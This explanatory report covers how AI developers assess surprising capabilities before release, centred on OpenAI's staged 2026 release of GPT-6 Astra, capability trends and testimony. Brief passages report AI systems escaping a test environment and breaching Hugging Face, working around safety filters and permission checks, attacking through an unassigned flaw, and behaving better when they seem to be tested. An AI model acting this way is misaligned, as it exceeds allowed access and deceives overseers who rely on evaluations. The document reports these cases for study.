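# How AI developers anticipate public reaction to new capabilities before release

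## What developers know before a release, and who responds to it

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability of its time. Its developer can study and use it for weeks or months before outsiders can, and often learns in that time that the model can do things they do not expect. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, reported spending six months on safety research and risk assessment before it released GPT-4 in 2023, according to *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). During such a period, the developer has to guess how people will respond to the news and decide what to tell them before the release. Saying too little leaves less time for the people who must adapt, but saying too much may frighten the public over a weak result or help an attacker.

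### One model from training to release

GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released on 3 September 2026, is a good example because the company published dated accounts of several stages. Until that day, Astra was an internal model, meaning one that its developer has trained and may be using but has not released.

While a model is in training, its developer knows the size of the run and can watch the model improve. Outsiders mostly learn about this afterwards. OpenAI told reporters on launch day that Astra came from its largest training run so far, on more than 100,000 processors in Texas, as Axios reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

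Developers also have an incomplete view of what their own models do. In July 2026 it came out that other OpenAI models had escaped their closed environment during a test and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI acknowledged in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had not been monitoring every run in which a model could use tools. It paused one kind of training on its newest models for two weeks and expanded the monitoring, which adds roughly 20% to the computing it covers.

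Firmer knowledge comes from capability evaluations, which test what a model can do. One of them, ExploitBench, gives a model 41 known flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, and has it try to turn each into a working attack. OpenAI's Astra got full marks even at the lowest reasoning effort tested, but OpenAI did not trust the score because Astra's memory of old flaws may have inflated it. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI's report on the model's tests, risks and safeguards, describes a task in which Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given, recalled a different one from 2024, and attacked through that instead. OpenAI then built a second test from 20 serious flaws that became public between June and August 2026, too late for Astra to have learned them in training. Astra scored 39.0% on this test and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 5.5%, according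 to OpenAI's launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*.

A developer's response to such results is set out in its safety framework, a written policy that ties measured capabilities to required safeguards and release decisions. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, counted twelve developers with published frameworks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Nine had set conditions for halting a release, and eight for halting development. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model with "High" capability needs safeguards before release, and a model with "Critical" capability needs them during development as well. In cybersecurity, a model can reach Critical by finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems without human help.

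On the night of 6 August OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra. It announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), it also told the White House about the expected delay, though it was not required to. Outsiders learned of the conclusion less than a day after OpenAI reached it, but had to wait weeks for the evidence because the August post contained no test scores.

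The evidence published in September was mixed. In one of OpenAI's own tests, Astra worked on a well-protected browser without expert guidance. After 29 hours it had an attack that escaped the browser's sandbox, but experts then found that this copy lacked some of the public version's protections. Astra needed 12 more hours to succeed against the official release. Irregular, an outside security laboratory, also found a large advance, with Astra solving 86 of 226 challenges and GPT-5.6 Sol solving 34, but saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. The definition of Critical depends on hardened targets, so the two results conflict on whether Astra meets it. Treating the model as Critical was the cautious reading, but people who had only the label in August could not have known that the evidence allowed another.

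Meanwhile, OpenAI was already using Astra internally. Internal deployment, in which a developer uses its own model for real work, can reveal behaviour too rare for tests to catch. Anthropic, a rival developer, monitored its staff's use of Claude Mythos 5.1 and found that the model worked around safety filters or broken permission checks in fewer than 0.01% of monitored cases. OpenAI also ran Astra in simulation on more than 54,000 tasks from its staff's coding work, and counted about half as many signs of serious misbehaviour as with GPT-5.6 Sol. But in almost 9% of the simulated tasks, Astra's written reasoning indicated that it was treating the task as a test, compared with under 1% in the original traffic, so part of the improvement may be due to Astra behaving better when it appears to be tested.

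Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, point out that a public release produces user reports, independent research and press coverage, whereas internal use produces no outside signal unless the company chooses to give one. The gap between what developers and outsiders know may widen. In *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, 20 researchers clearly addressed whether companies would release models capable of AI research. Half expected companies to keep these models to themselves and only a fifth expected public deployment, though some thought that some of the news would get out through leaks and boasting.

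The safety review comes next. At OpenAI, staff wrote an internal report on Astra's safeguards, a Safety Advisory Group used it to make a recommendation, and the company's leaders decided that the safeguards were sufficient. OpenAI gave the public a summary because, it said, the full report contained details that could help attackers. That is a sound reason to leave details out, but nobody outside the company can check it.

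OpenAI then released Astra in stages. A staged release can proceed by model size, user group or function, and developers have used the approach since at least GPT-2 in 2019. In June 2026, Anthropic released one model in two forms: Claude Fable 5 for general use, with blocks on high-risk work in biology and cybersecurity, and Claude Mythos 5, without the relevant blocks, for a few trusted partners. OpenAI first gave Astra to a limited set of organizations on 3 September. Hall (2026) reported in *OpenAI releasing major upgrade to ChatGPT and Codex with GPT-6 Astra* that business customers and subscribers to the more expensive Pro plans got access a day later. The $20 plan followed some days after that, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI's most powerful AI model is now available*. Only a small group of testers had access to the strongest cybersecurity functions.

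After general release, the developer loses most of its head start, and outsiders begin to find things it missed. The developer also keeps revising its own documentation. Six days after Astra's launch, OpenAI added a caution to the system card that observing no failures does not establish reliability across settings. Later that month, it corrected health scores that a faulty test configuration had distorted.

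### The people who respond

Users can adopt a model, pay for it, complain, cancel, or look for ways around its restrictions. Two days before Astra's launch, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) warned users that safety checks would sometimes interrupt legitimate work. After the launch, paying subscribers were angry about a different problem, having to wait. Chief executive Sam Altman publicly apologised and the company reset usage limits as compensation, according to Free Press Journal's *Sam Altman Apologises For 'Messy' ChatGPT-6 Astra Rollout*.

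Experts in an affected field can test a claim, build on it or dispute it, and their verdict shapes what other people believe. At launch OpenAI published a proof, produced with Astra's help, that infinitely many pairs of prime numbers lie at most 186 apart, down from the previous best bound of 240. Mathematicians can judge such a proof without access to the model, whereas a security specialist who hears that a model broke into an unnamed browser has much less evidence to assess. Developers can also consult experts before launch. OpenAI surveyed 14 of them when it set provisional danger thresholds for several of Astra's biology tests.

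Defenders and attackers read the same announcement, and each group tries to act before the other. Defenders, including the firms and volunteers who maintain widely used software, can repair flaws if someone reports them in time. Attackers can look for the same flaws or try to get the model to help with requests it would normally refuse. OpenAI reported the flaws its model Astra had found to the maintainers and did not publish the product names. It also set the model to treat the two groups differently. Astra completed 2.4% of requests to write a demonstration attack under ordinary safeguards and 92% under Daybreak Blue, the company's programme for vetted defenders.

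Rival developers can release their own models sooner, copy a safeguard, or refuse to slow down. Anthropic, Meta and Google all announced updates to their leading models in the week of Astra's launch. There is no evidence that Astra caused this, but a developer planning a pause has to expect that others will keep going. In February 2026, Anthropic withdrew an earlier commitment to pause training if its models advanced faster than its ability to control them. It argued that the world could become less safe if one company paused while less careful ones continued.

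Investors can supply or withdraw money, and they respond to more than a model's capabilities. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that shares in SoftBank, an OpenAI investor, and the chipmaker Kioxia fell in June 2026 on news from an OpenAI staff meeting. Altman had told staff that the next model would reach customers in stages and that the company might delay its stock market listing to 2027. The possible delay seems to have caused the fall, so the episode is poor evidence of how investors react to news about a model.

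Governments have the widest choice of responses, from asking questions to stopping a release. That same month the White House asked OpenAI to restrict GPT-5.6 to partners the government had approved. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), this was the first time the US government had made such a request of an American AI company before a launch. OpenAI complied, limiting access to around 20 organizations, but said it did not want government-controlled access to become usual. *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo* reports that the government went further with Anthropic, forcing it to suspend a model and two weeks later allowing it to offer Claude Mythos 5 to roughly 100 companies and federal agencies. By August officials were briefing companies on a process for reviewing models before release, but had not decided how long a review would take or who would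 see the models.

The general public mostly acts through the other groups, as voters, customers and readers of the news. It also has the least information. Many people will never use the model, but it will still affect their work or the security of their bank.

### Preparing people and protecting the company

A developer may discuss a capability before release to prepare people for its effects, to protect its own reputation, sales or legal position, or to do both in one announcement.

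Suppose that a company called Larkfield discovers that its internal model can find dangerous faults in the software of hospital infusion pumps. Larkfield announces the discovery, sends the faults to the manufacturers, delays the release by eight weeks and offers hospitals a monitored version first. This gives manufacturers time to repair the faults and hospitals time to plan. Larkfield also benefits, because investors learn that its model is ahead of its rivals', hospitals become its first customers, and its lawyers can show that it gave warning if a pump later fails. Since every sentence of the announcement both prepares people and helps the company, its motive would be easier to judge from the test results it disclosed and whether it contacted the manufacturers. A company that wanted only to prepare people would report how many pumps it had tested and how often the model had been wrong,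 even if the figures were unimpressive. If it wanted only the credit, it could issue the press release without ever writing to the manufacturers.

When OpenAI released Astra, it restricted the model's attack skills while courting customers for defensive cybersecurity, which it regards as a critical source of revenue, Fortune (2026) reported. The launch post introduced Astra as "the world's most intelligent and aligned model", but disclosed further down that its written reasoning had become harder to monitor. A table in the same post showed Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 beating Astra on a general index of intelligence, 65.7 to 61.2. *Behold Mythos!* notes that some observers also suspect Anthropic of emphasizing safety to persuade the market that it has the most powerful technology, though the article itself considers the split between a restricted and a general model reasonable.

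The delays are evidence against the simplest version of that suspicion, that OpenAI wanted only publicity. OpenAI held back parts of Astra's development and release for several weeks and paid for the extra monitoring, neither of which it needed to do for publicity alone. But a second Hugging Face incident would have hurt OpenAI too, so the expense suggests that it took the danger seriously without showing whether it was worried about harm to itself, to others or both.

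A developer may also stay silent to protect itself. In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) argue for more openness, but they concede that a developer who reports that its models work with little human oversight may attract public or regulatory scrutiny. A self-protective company therefore has reason to advertise how strong its model is and to keep quiet about how it uses the model internally. Motives are hard to establish from outside. It is easier to assess whether an announcement gave manufacturers, hospitals or officials information they could act on, and how long they had to act.

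### The order of the work

A developer with a surprising result first has to check whether it is real, because a leaked answer or a badly built test can produce a false one. It then has to weigh the testimony of its own staff and early testers, who know the model best but often have a stake in its success. For example, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, was launching a product at the Astra briefing when he said he personally believed the company had reached artificial general intelligence, roughly the point at which AI matches people across most kinds of work. Once the developer has settled on a view of the capability, it can forecast how each group will respond, decide what to disclose, to whom and when, and stage access accordingly. Finally, it submits these decisions to outside checks, some of which the law now requires.

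In practice the steps overlap. OpenAI disclosed its suspicion about Astra after only a few days of testing, and kept testing until it confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September. If it had waited for that confirmation, the public would have had two days' notice of the launch instead of 27.

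## Checking whether a surprising result departs from the trend

A developer can tell whether a result is surprising only if it wrote down what it expected before the tests began, because people who have seen an impressive result are bad at remembering what they had expected. The expectation can be a forecast, a trend through earlier models' scores or the opinion of staff. Larkfield, the imaginary company with the infusion pumps, might record that its last two models broke into one and two of its 20 test pumps respectively, that it expects the next to break into three or four, and that more than six would need an explanation.

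Much of the value of writing down numerical forecasts is that they can show when even specialists were wrong. In 2026, after an 11-week study of Anthropic's models, METR estimated that their capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year, so his highest figure was the lowest in METR's range. If Greenblatt had predicted only "some acceleration", nobody could tell how far off he was.

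### Running the test under fair conditions

Elicitation means the prompts, tools, computing time and further training that testers use to bring out a model's full ability. Prompting alone can miss much of that ability. An experiment in METR's *Notes*, a collection of its shorter research updates, tested whether reasoning models can control what they write in their reasoning when a user asks them to. After a little extra training on examples of this task, four models' average success on unfamiliar tasks rose from 2.9% to 8.8%. The training may have taught the models something new as well as revealing what they could already do, but a developer that had only tried prompts would have underestimated how close the models were to having this ability.

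A lenient scoring rule causes the opposite mistake. SWE-bench Verified, a popular programming benchmark, gives a model real software bugs to fix and accepts a fix if it passes automated tests. METR had the software's maintainers review fixes by recent AI agents that had passed these tests, and the maintainers would have rejected roughly half.

Developers need to test earlier models under the same conditions as the new one. They keep improving their tools and prompts, so an old model's published score often comes from worse conditions, which makes the new model's lead look larger than it is. Suppose Larkfield's previous model broke into a certain pump on 20% of attempts, and the company allowed it one attempt. With five independent attempts, the same model would succeed at least once with probability 1 − 0.8^5, or 67%. If Larkfield gives its new model five attempts and it succeeds at least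 once 67% of the time, the company has found no progress, but it can only learn this by running the old model again with five attempts.

Computing time has a similar effect. In The Transcript Desk's interview *OpenAI's Yann Dubois*, Dubois, who works on training at OpenAI, discussed how GPT-5.5 Pro computes for longer than GPT-5.5 Thinking, answers more slowly and is more likely to be right. A developer can tell whether a model is better or only more expensive to run by comparing models at several levels of spending. A reader of Redwood Research's *Most recent progress probably isn't from unsustainable inference scaling* proposed a longer-run check of whether the cost of running models on a set of tasks doubles faster than the length of the tasks they can complete. If it does, progress is getting more expensive. The article itself concludes that such spending probably does not explain most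 of the recent gains.

Restricting a model's resources can also change whether a result appears to depart from the trend. In *Have AI capabilities accelerated?*, the research group Epoch AI fitted eight candidate curves to each of four measures of progress to look for a change of pace. Three of the measures sped up around the time that reasoning models arrived. The fourth used WeirdML V2, a programming benchmark that allows five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and a single straight line fitted it best. Epoch AI suggests that recent training has not focused on working under such restrictions. A developer that tested only on WeirdML would have missed the acceleration, but without any test of that kind it might have assumed that the acceleration was universal.

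Contamination, in which test answers or close copies of them get into the training data, is a particular problem when checking a trend. Newer models have usually learned from more recent text, including discussions of public benchmarks, so scores can rise from one generation to the next without any gain in ability. OpenAI addressed this for Astra by building a test from flaws that became public too late to be in the training data. This works for a single comparison but has to be repeated for every new model. A model can also recognise that it is being tested even when the questions are new. For a November 2026 entry in METR's *Notes*, Girit, Hariharan and Shor had AI agents investigate 19 alignment tests and 36 capability tests. Recent models were increasingly able to tell the two kinds apart, often because an environment looked fake.

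With their strongest models, developers most often run into saturation, which means that leading models score too high on a benchmark for it to tell them apart. METR's best-known measure, the time horizon, is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model can complete about half the time. METR estimated a time horizon of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026. That was twice the figure for the previous leader two months earlier. But *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) points out that the confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours, because the model had solved some of the hardest tasks in the set and METR had little left with which to estimate its upper limit. The apparent doubling could therefore have been largely noise.

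METR had already enlarged its task set from 170 to 228, according to *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), and increased the number of tasks that take a person eight hours or more from 14 to 31. For the earlier Claude Opus 4.5, this cut the upper bound on the model's time horizon from 4.4 times the central estimate to 2.3 times. However, METR had measured how long people took on only five of the 31 long tasks and had estimated the rest. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis, examined the effect of such uncertainty. The doubling time of horizons changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could shift an individual model's horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. This is a problem for a developer with one new model, which has to judge a single point rather than the slope through many.

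### Why steady improvement can look sudden

Even a well-run test can mislead developers about how abruptly an ability appeared. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022), by Deep Ganguli and colleagues at Anthropic, explains that a model's average error in predicting text falls along a smooth, forecastable curve as developers add computing power, data and parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Particular skills improve less predictably. In the GPT-3 family, a model with 13 billion parameters got 8% of three-digit additions right, and one with 175 billion got 80%.

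In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Jason Wei and colleagues collected many examples of abilities that smaller models lack and larger ones have. They called these abilities emergent because they could not be predicted by extrapolating from the smaller models' scores. Such abilities make it harder to warn the public in advance, because scores on a dangerous skill might stay near zero for several generations of models and then jump in the next.

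Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that sudden jumps in ability can result from how tests are scored. More than 92% of the emergent abilities they examined in a large collection of tests appeared under two scoring rules, both of which gave no credit for a nearly correct answer. When they rescored GPT-3's arithmetic by how far each answer was from the right one, the sudden jump became a gradual improvement.

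For example, a ten-step task might be scored as correct only if every step is right. If the model gets each step right with probability p, independently of the others, it succeeds at the whole task with probability p^10.

| Accuracy on each step | Success on the whole task |
|---|---|
| 0.80 | 11% |
| 0.85 | 20% |
| 0.90 | 35% |
| 0.95 | 60% |
| 0.99 | 90% |

Between the first and fourth rows, accuracy on each step rises by 15 percentage points, while success on the whole task rises by 49. Someone who saw only the second column might suspect a breakthrough. Dubois similarly said that AI progress feels sudden because models had become reliable enough to be useful as their error rate at each step fell.

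A hospital is still in more danger from a model that completes six attacks in ten than from one that completes one in ten, even if accuracy on each step rose smoothly between them. But the calculation may help a developer forecast the jump. If Larkfield had measured accuracy on each step for several models and found it rising from 0.80 to 0.85 to 0.90, it could have predicted about 0.95 for the next model, which gives a success rate near 60%, and written to the manufacturers sooner. The formula has limits, because a model that notices and corrects its own mistakes will do better than p^10, and success on a task with one very hard step may depend almost entirely on that step.

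In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Zhengxiao Du and colleagues trained models of different sizes and compared them at points where they predicted text equally well. On some tests, performance stayed at the level of guessing until prediction error fell below a threshold, even under scoring rules that gave partial credit. Schaeffer and others found in 2024 that multiple-choice scores are also hard to forecast because they depend on the probability a model gives to each wrong answer. A developer should therefore try a more gradual scoring rule before calling a jump real, but cannot assume that every jump will disappear.

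### Testing Claude Fable 5.2 against the trend

A broad index is less exposed to the quirks of one test. Epoch AI's Epoch Capabilities Index, or ECI, merges results from many benchmarks into one number, so that it can compare models that took different tests. Epoch AI assigns each model a capability C, and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope a, and looks for the values that best reproduce the models' actual scores under this formula:

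score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. Epoch AI fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, at 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, at 150.

In September 2026 Epoch AI reported that the best score had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. GPT-6 Astra, released on 3 September, held the record at 169 until Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released on 9 November, scored 174, according to *The Epoch Brief* of 11 November. At 14 points a year, the expected gain over the 67 days between the releases was about 2.6 points (14 × 67/365). The actual gain was 5 points, and the extra 2.4 equal about nine weeks of progress at that rate.

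Whether nine weeks is a real departure from the trend depends on the index's error. Subtracting one score from another combines their errors. If, for illustration, both scores had a standard error of 2 points, the difference would have a standard error of 2.8, and a gain of 5 would be consistent with an expected gain of 2.6. For the extra 2.4 points to be two standard errors above the trend, each score would need a standard error below about 0.9. Precision is hardest to get at the top of the scale, where models have saturated many of the benchmarks and the few that remain largely determine the score. Record scores are also biased upward, since a model is more likely to set a record when random error has raised its score.

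Release dates don't show when each company first had its model. OpenAI delayed Astra for safety work and was already testing it by 6 August. Counting from that day, the gap is 95 days and the predicted gain is 3.6 points, which removes nearly half of the surprise. Anthropic must also have had Fable 5.2 for some time before releasing it. A fair comparison would use the date each company first had a model of that strength, but only the companies know those dates.

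The choice of trend matters even more. METR's study of Anthropic used the company's own version of the index and included unreleased models. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, writes that the line through those scores becomes about twice as steep around October 2025. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, gives the steeper slope as 29 points a year. At that rate, the expected gain over 67 days is 5.3 points, which puts Fable 5.2 almost exactly on trend. The two versions of the index may not match exactly, but the comparison shows how a model that surprises outsiders can be routine to the people who built it.

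The steeper line is open to dispute. dprkay redrew METR's graph several ways, with only public models, with only Anthropic's largest models and without trend lines, and found that a single jump at Claude Mythos followed by a milder increase in slope fit the points quite well. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist compared the companies separately in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024. OpenAI's pace roughly doubled in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and Anthropic's roughly doubled in late 2025. On this reading, Anthropic may have benefited from the same training methods a year later, which would explain its speedup without AI-assisted research. METR attributes about 80% of the speedup to AI assistance, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence for that figure.

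As *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y* argues, the intervals on the ECI come from modelling assumptions, much as those on an IQ scale do, so a gain from 169 to 174 need not be the same improvement as one from 129 to 134. A developer can use the index to see that a model is ahead of the trend, but not to work out which hospital, bank or profession to tell.

### Pretraining loss as an early signal

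Pretraining loss is available earlier in a model's development than benchmark scores. In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, a model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across an enormous body of text. The loss measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Testers give the model the first three words and look up the probability it assigned to "chocolate". They do the same for every token in the test text, take the negative natural logarithm of each probability and average the results. This average is the loss, also called log-perplexity, and lower is better.

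Companies used to guard their models' loss figures closely. On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by its chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, gave figures for models going back to GPT-3.5, measured on code from the company's own systems. GPT-3.5, the basis of the original ChatGPT, had a loss of about 0.99. GPT-4 reached about 0.91 and could make good use of written reasoning. Pachocki wrote that transformative abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics appeared below 0.8, and that a model at about 0.76 produced the mathematical results that a later section examines. A loss of 0.99 means that the model typically gave the correct next token a 37% chance, and 0.76 means 47%. This modest improvement in prediction accompanied the change from a fluent chatbot to a system that could do original mathematics.

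Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at a loss of 0.68 to 0.70, where the typical probability is about 50%. But he admits that he does not know what they will be, and that OpenAI may not be testing for them today. Ganguli and colleagues described the same problem in 2022. A developer can know that a stronger model is coming without knowing what it will do, which makes it awkward to warn the public.

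The figures also showed a surprising acceleration in the decline of loss. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's data. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times faster. At the newer rate, loss would fall from 0.76 into Pachocki's window in about five or six months, compared with around three years at the older rate.

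That forecast relies on a handful of models released within a few months, and the sevenfold figure could exaggerate the change in several ways. Between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens. Longer tokens are harder to predict, so without a correction the switch would hide some of the earlier progress and make the first line too flat. Zvi Mowshowitz raises this problem in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* and also reports the philosopher Toby Ord's worry that the graph's shape is an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts that it is, though OpenAI acknowledges that its test text is small.

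If the drop is real, it may still have an ordinary cause. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI had struggled to enlarge its pretraining for two years, then applied two years of accumulated research and unused computing power almost at once. OpenAI similarly attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term research and investment in computing and only a smaller part to automation, although AI has made meaningful contributions to the design of its latest models. A backlog can be used up only once, whereas AI that improves its successors could keep the line steep. Raschka asks for the same graph with training computation in place of dates, which would help settle the matter by showing whether OpenAI was getting more from each unit of computation or simply using more.

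Anthropic published its figures on 4 December. Kaplan (2026), the company's chief science officer, agreed in a reply titled *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss can forecast a model's strength after pretraining. The accompanying graphs included three unreleased models. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reported that the one from November had a much lower loss and a clearly higher capability score than Fable 5.2. Anthropic therefore knows a few weeks or months in advance where the next point on the public trend is likely to fall.

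However, a surprise may not show up in loss at all, because loss doesn't reflect anything that happens after pretraining, most importantly reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success. *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI"AI 限速"倡议*, by the Chinese technology site IT之家, collects Kaplan's comparisons of OpenAI models. The capability scores come from Anthropic's version of the ECI.

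| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss, but o3 scores 22 points higher, which is more than a year and a half of progress at 14 points a year. A developer that tracked only loss would not have predicted this gain.

In 2026, OpenAI's loss has broken sharply from its trend, while the ECI has not. METR researchers offered a hypothesis to explain this on 5 December, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). They suggested that models differ in how well they use additional output, such as longer written reasoning, so a model's advantage may depend on how much it is allowed to write. If the hypothesis is right, developers should test new models with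 ample computing power before concluding that a fall in loss has produced nothing unusual.

Pachocki also proposes that developers agree on a common limit, based on loss and other measurements, and not train past it until their ability to understand and monitor AI reaches a specific milestone. They would then set the next limit. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* notes that he did not name a first limit or a date.

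Loss is hard to compare across companies because they use different tokenizers and test texts. Microsoft could report a directly comparable loss of 0.819 for its MAI-2 Base model only because OpenAI shared its test set and the two companies use the same tokenizer. Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's AI chief, suggested measuring loss per byte of text in future, which would remove the effect of the tokenizer but not of the choice of text. Kaplan objects that a limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3, and that it might push developers towards more reinforcement learning, where badly designed rewards can teach a model to chase scores. He would combine several measures, including benchmarks of the finished model and direct tests of whether it can evade monitoring. Pachocki concedes that loss misses advances outside pretraining, and his proposal already allows for other measurements,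 so they disagree mainly about how much weight to give loss.

### Smooth progress and volatile opinion

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026) that public opinion about AI swings back and forth while capabilities improve smoothly. If so, most surprises happen because people haven't been following the trend, and a developer could prevent many of them by showing it to people.

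The reception of GPT-4.5 partly supports him. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* recounts that headlines in late 2024 said making models larger had stopped producing gains, and that many people took the disappointing release of GPT-4.5 the following February as confirmation. Yet GPT-4.5's loss was 0.028 lower than GPT-4o's, which was more than a year's improvement at the rate of the time. The critics were partly right, because o1 was already available and scored higher on Anthropic's index. Progress had moved from pretraining to reasoning, so people who tracked only model size thought it had stopped.

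The trend breaks fit Amodei's account less well. Epoch AI found an acceleration in 2024, METR found one at Anthropic from late 2025, and OpenAI's loss turned sharply downwards a month after Amodei's essay appeared. These findings do not refute smoothness in the narrow sense, because a trend can change slope without jumping. But a developer extrapolating from last year's trend could misjudge the pace of progress by a factor of two, or seven if it relied on loss. An index that averages many benchmarks also tends to look smooth even when individual abilities arrive abruptly, and the public mostly encounters individual abilities.

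The scores also can't show what shape the curve will take. *AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially* (2026) fitted recent progress with a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that climbs steeply and then levels off, but acknowledged that data alone could not rule out an exponential. The two curves give very different forecasts over several years, but usually similar ones over the two or three months between one model and the next. The short forecast is therefore enough for a developer preparing a release, as long as the developer checks each time whether the trend has bent.

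## Weighing what researchers say about a new model

People who use an unreleased model every day may notice a change in it before it shows up on any benchmark. Some of their impressions reach the public through interviews, posts and leaks. A researcher's shock is evidence that the model did something that researcher didn't expect, so others can learn little from it unless the expectation was reasonable. For example, an engineer at Larkfield who last tried the company's model a year ago might be astonished by a skill that colleagues have used for months.

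How much a report should change a developer's estimate also depends on how likely the same report would be if the model were an ordinary upgrade. Suppose Larkfield's managers think there is a 20% chance that their new model is a real leap. If it is, there is a 90% chance that staff will call it amazing. But the staff are enthusiastic, and there is a 60% chance that they would say the same of an ordinary upgrade. Hearing the praise therefore raises the chance of a leap only to 27%. A report that the model broke into a pump that the security team had failed to break into for a year would be stronger evidence. If the chance of hearing this were also 90% after a real leap, but only 10% after an ordinary upgrade, it would raise the chance of a leap to 69%.

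### Grading a report

First-hand reports deserve more weight than relayed ones, because caveats tend to disappear as a story passes from the person who ran the experiment to a manager and then to the public. If five colleagues praise a model after seeing the same chart of its scores, their praise adds almost no information beyond the chart. If Larkfield collected their impressions before circulating the scores, each would be a partly independent observation.

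A report should also be specific enough to be proved wrong. Anyone with access to a model can check a claim that it rewrote the pump's control software in a day without help, but not a claim that it "feels different". Forecasts expressed as probabilities are harder to grade. After METR published its study of Anthropic in November 2026, Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI with human feedback, spoke of a material risk of AI takeover within six to twelve months, according to Zvi Mowshowitz. If someone puts that risk at 10% and a sceptic puts it at 1%, a year without a takeover only slightly favours the sceptic, since both thought that outcome more likely. Mowshowitz similarly warns against calling such forecasters discredited if 2027 passes quietly, though he also thinks many people changed their forecasts too much after METR's study.

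A speaker's interests affect how credible a claim is. In *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, Kahn (2026) reported that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had described the growing dangers of AI and said he hoped the industry would slow down. A slowdown would cost OpenAI money, so his warning is more credible than a boast at a product launch. But there is still some self-interest in it, because a slowdown that bound every company would also hold back OpenAI's rivals.

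Finally, a report that a model succeeded should include how many times it failed. If a model has a 1% chance of breaking into a pump on each independent attempt, it has an 87% chance of succeeding at least once in 200 attempts (1 − 0.99^200). An engineer who mentions only the success makes the result sound dramatic and leaves out that the model almost always fails. Both the success and the failure rate matter to a hospital, since an attacker can also make 200 attempts, but they call for different announcements.

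### OpenAI's measurements and its staff's opinions

On 18 November 2026, OpenAI published measurements and testimony about the agents that write and run code for its researchers. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the agents' estimated success rate on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. On tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%.

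These figures come from real assignments, which makes them more relevant to research than most benchmarks, but they are estimates. OpenAI's first *Research acceleration* report, from September, describes using an AI classifier to judge whether an agent succeeded, leaving out uncertain cases, and estimating how long a person would have needed. It also reports that over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the previous six months needed at least one human intervention.

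The tasks researchers choose to give agents also change over time. If agents always completed 60% of easy assignments and 10% of hard ones, increasing the share of easy assignments from 26% to 72% would raise the overall success rate from 23% to 46% without any improvement in the agents. OpenAI warned that changes in what researchers delegate may explain part of the rise, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación* (2026).

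The size of this effect depends on which tasks became more common, because success varies greatly between tasks. The figures below come from OpenAI and from *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT about OpenAI's report.

| Work given to the agents | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
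| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
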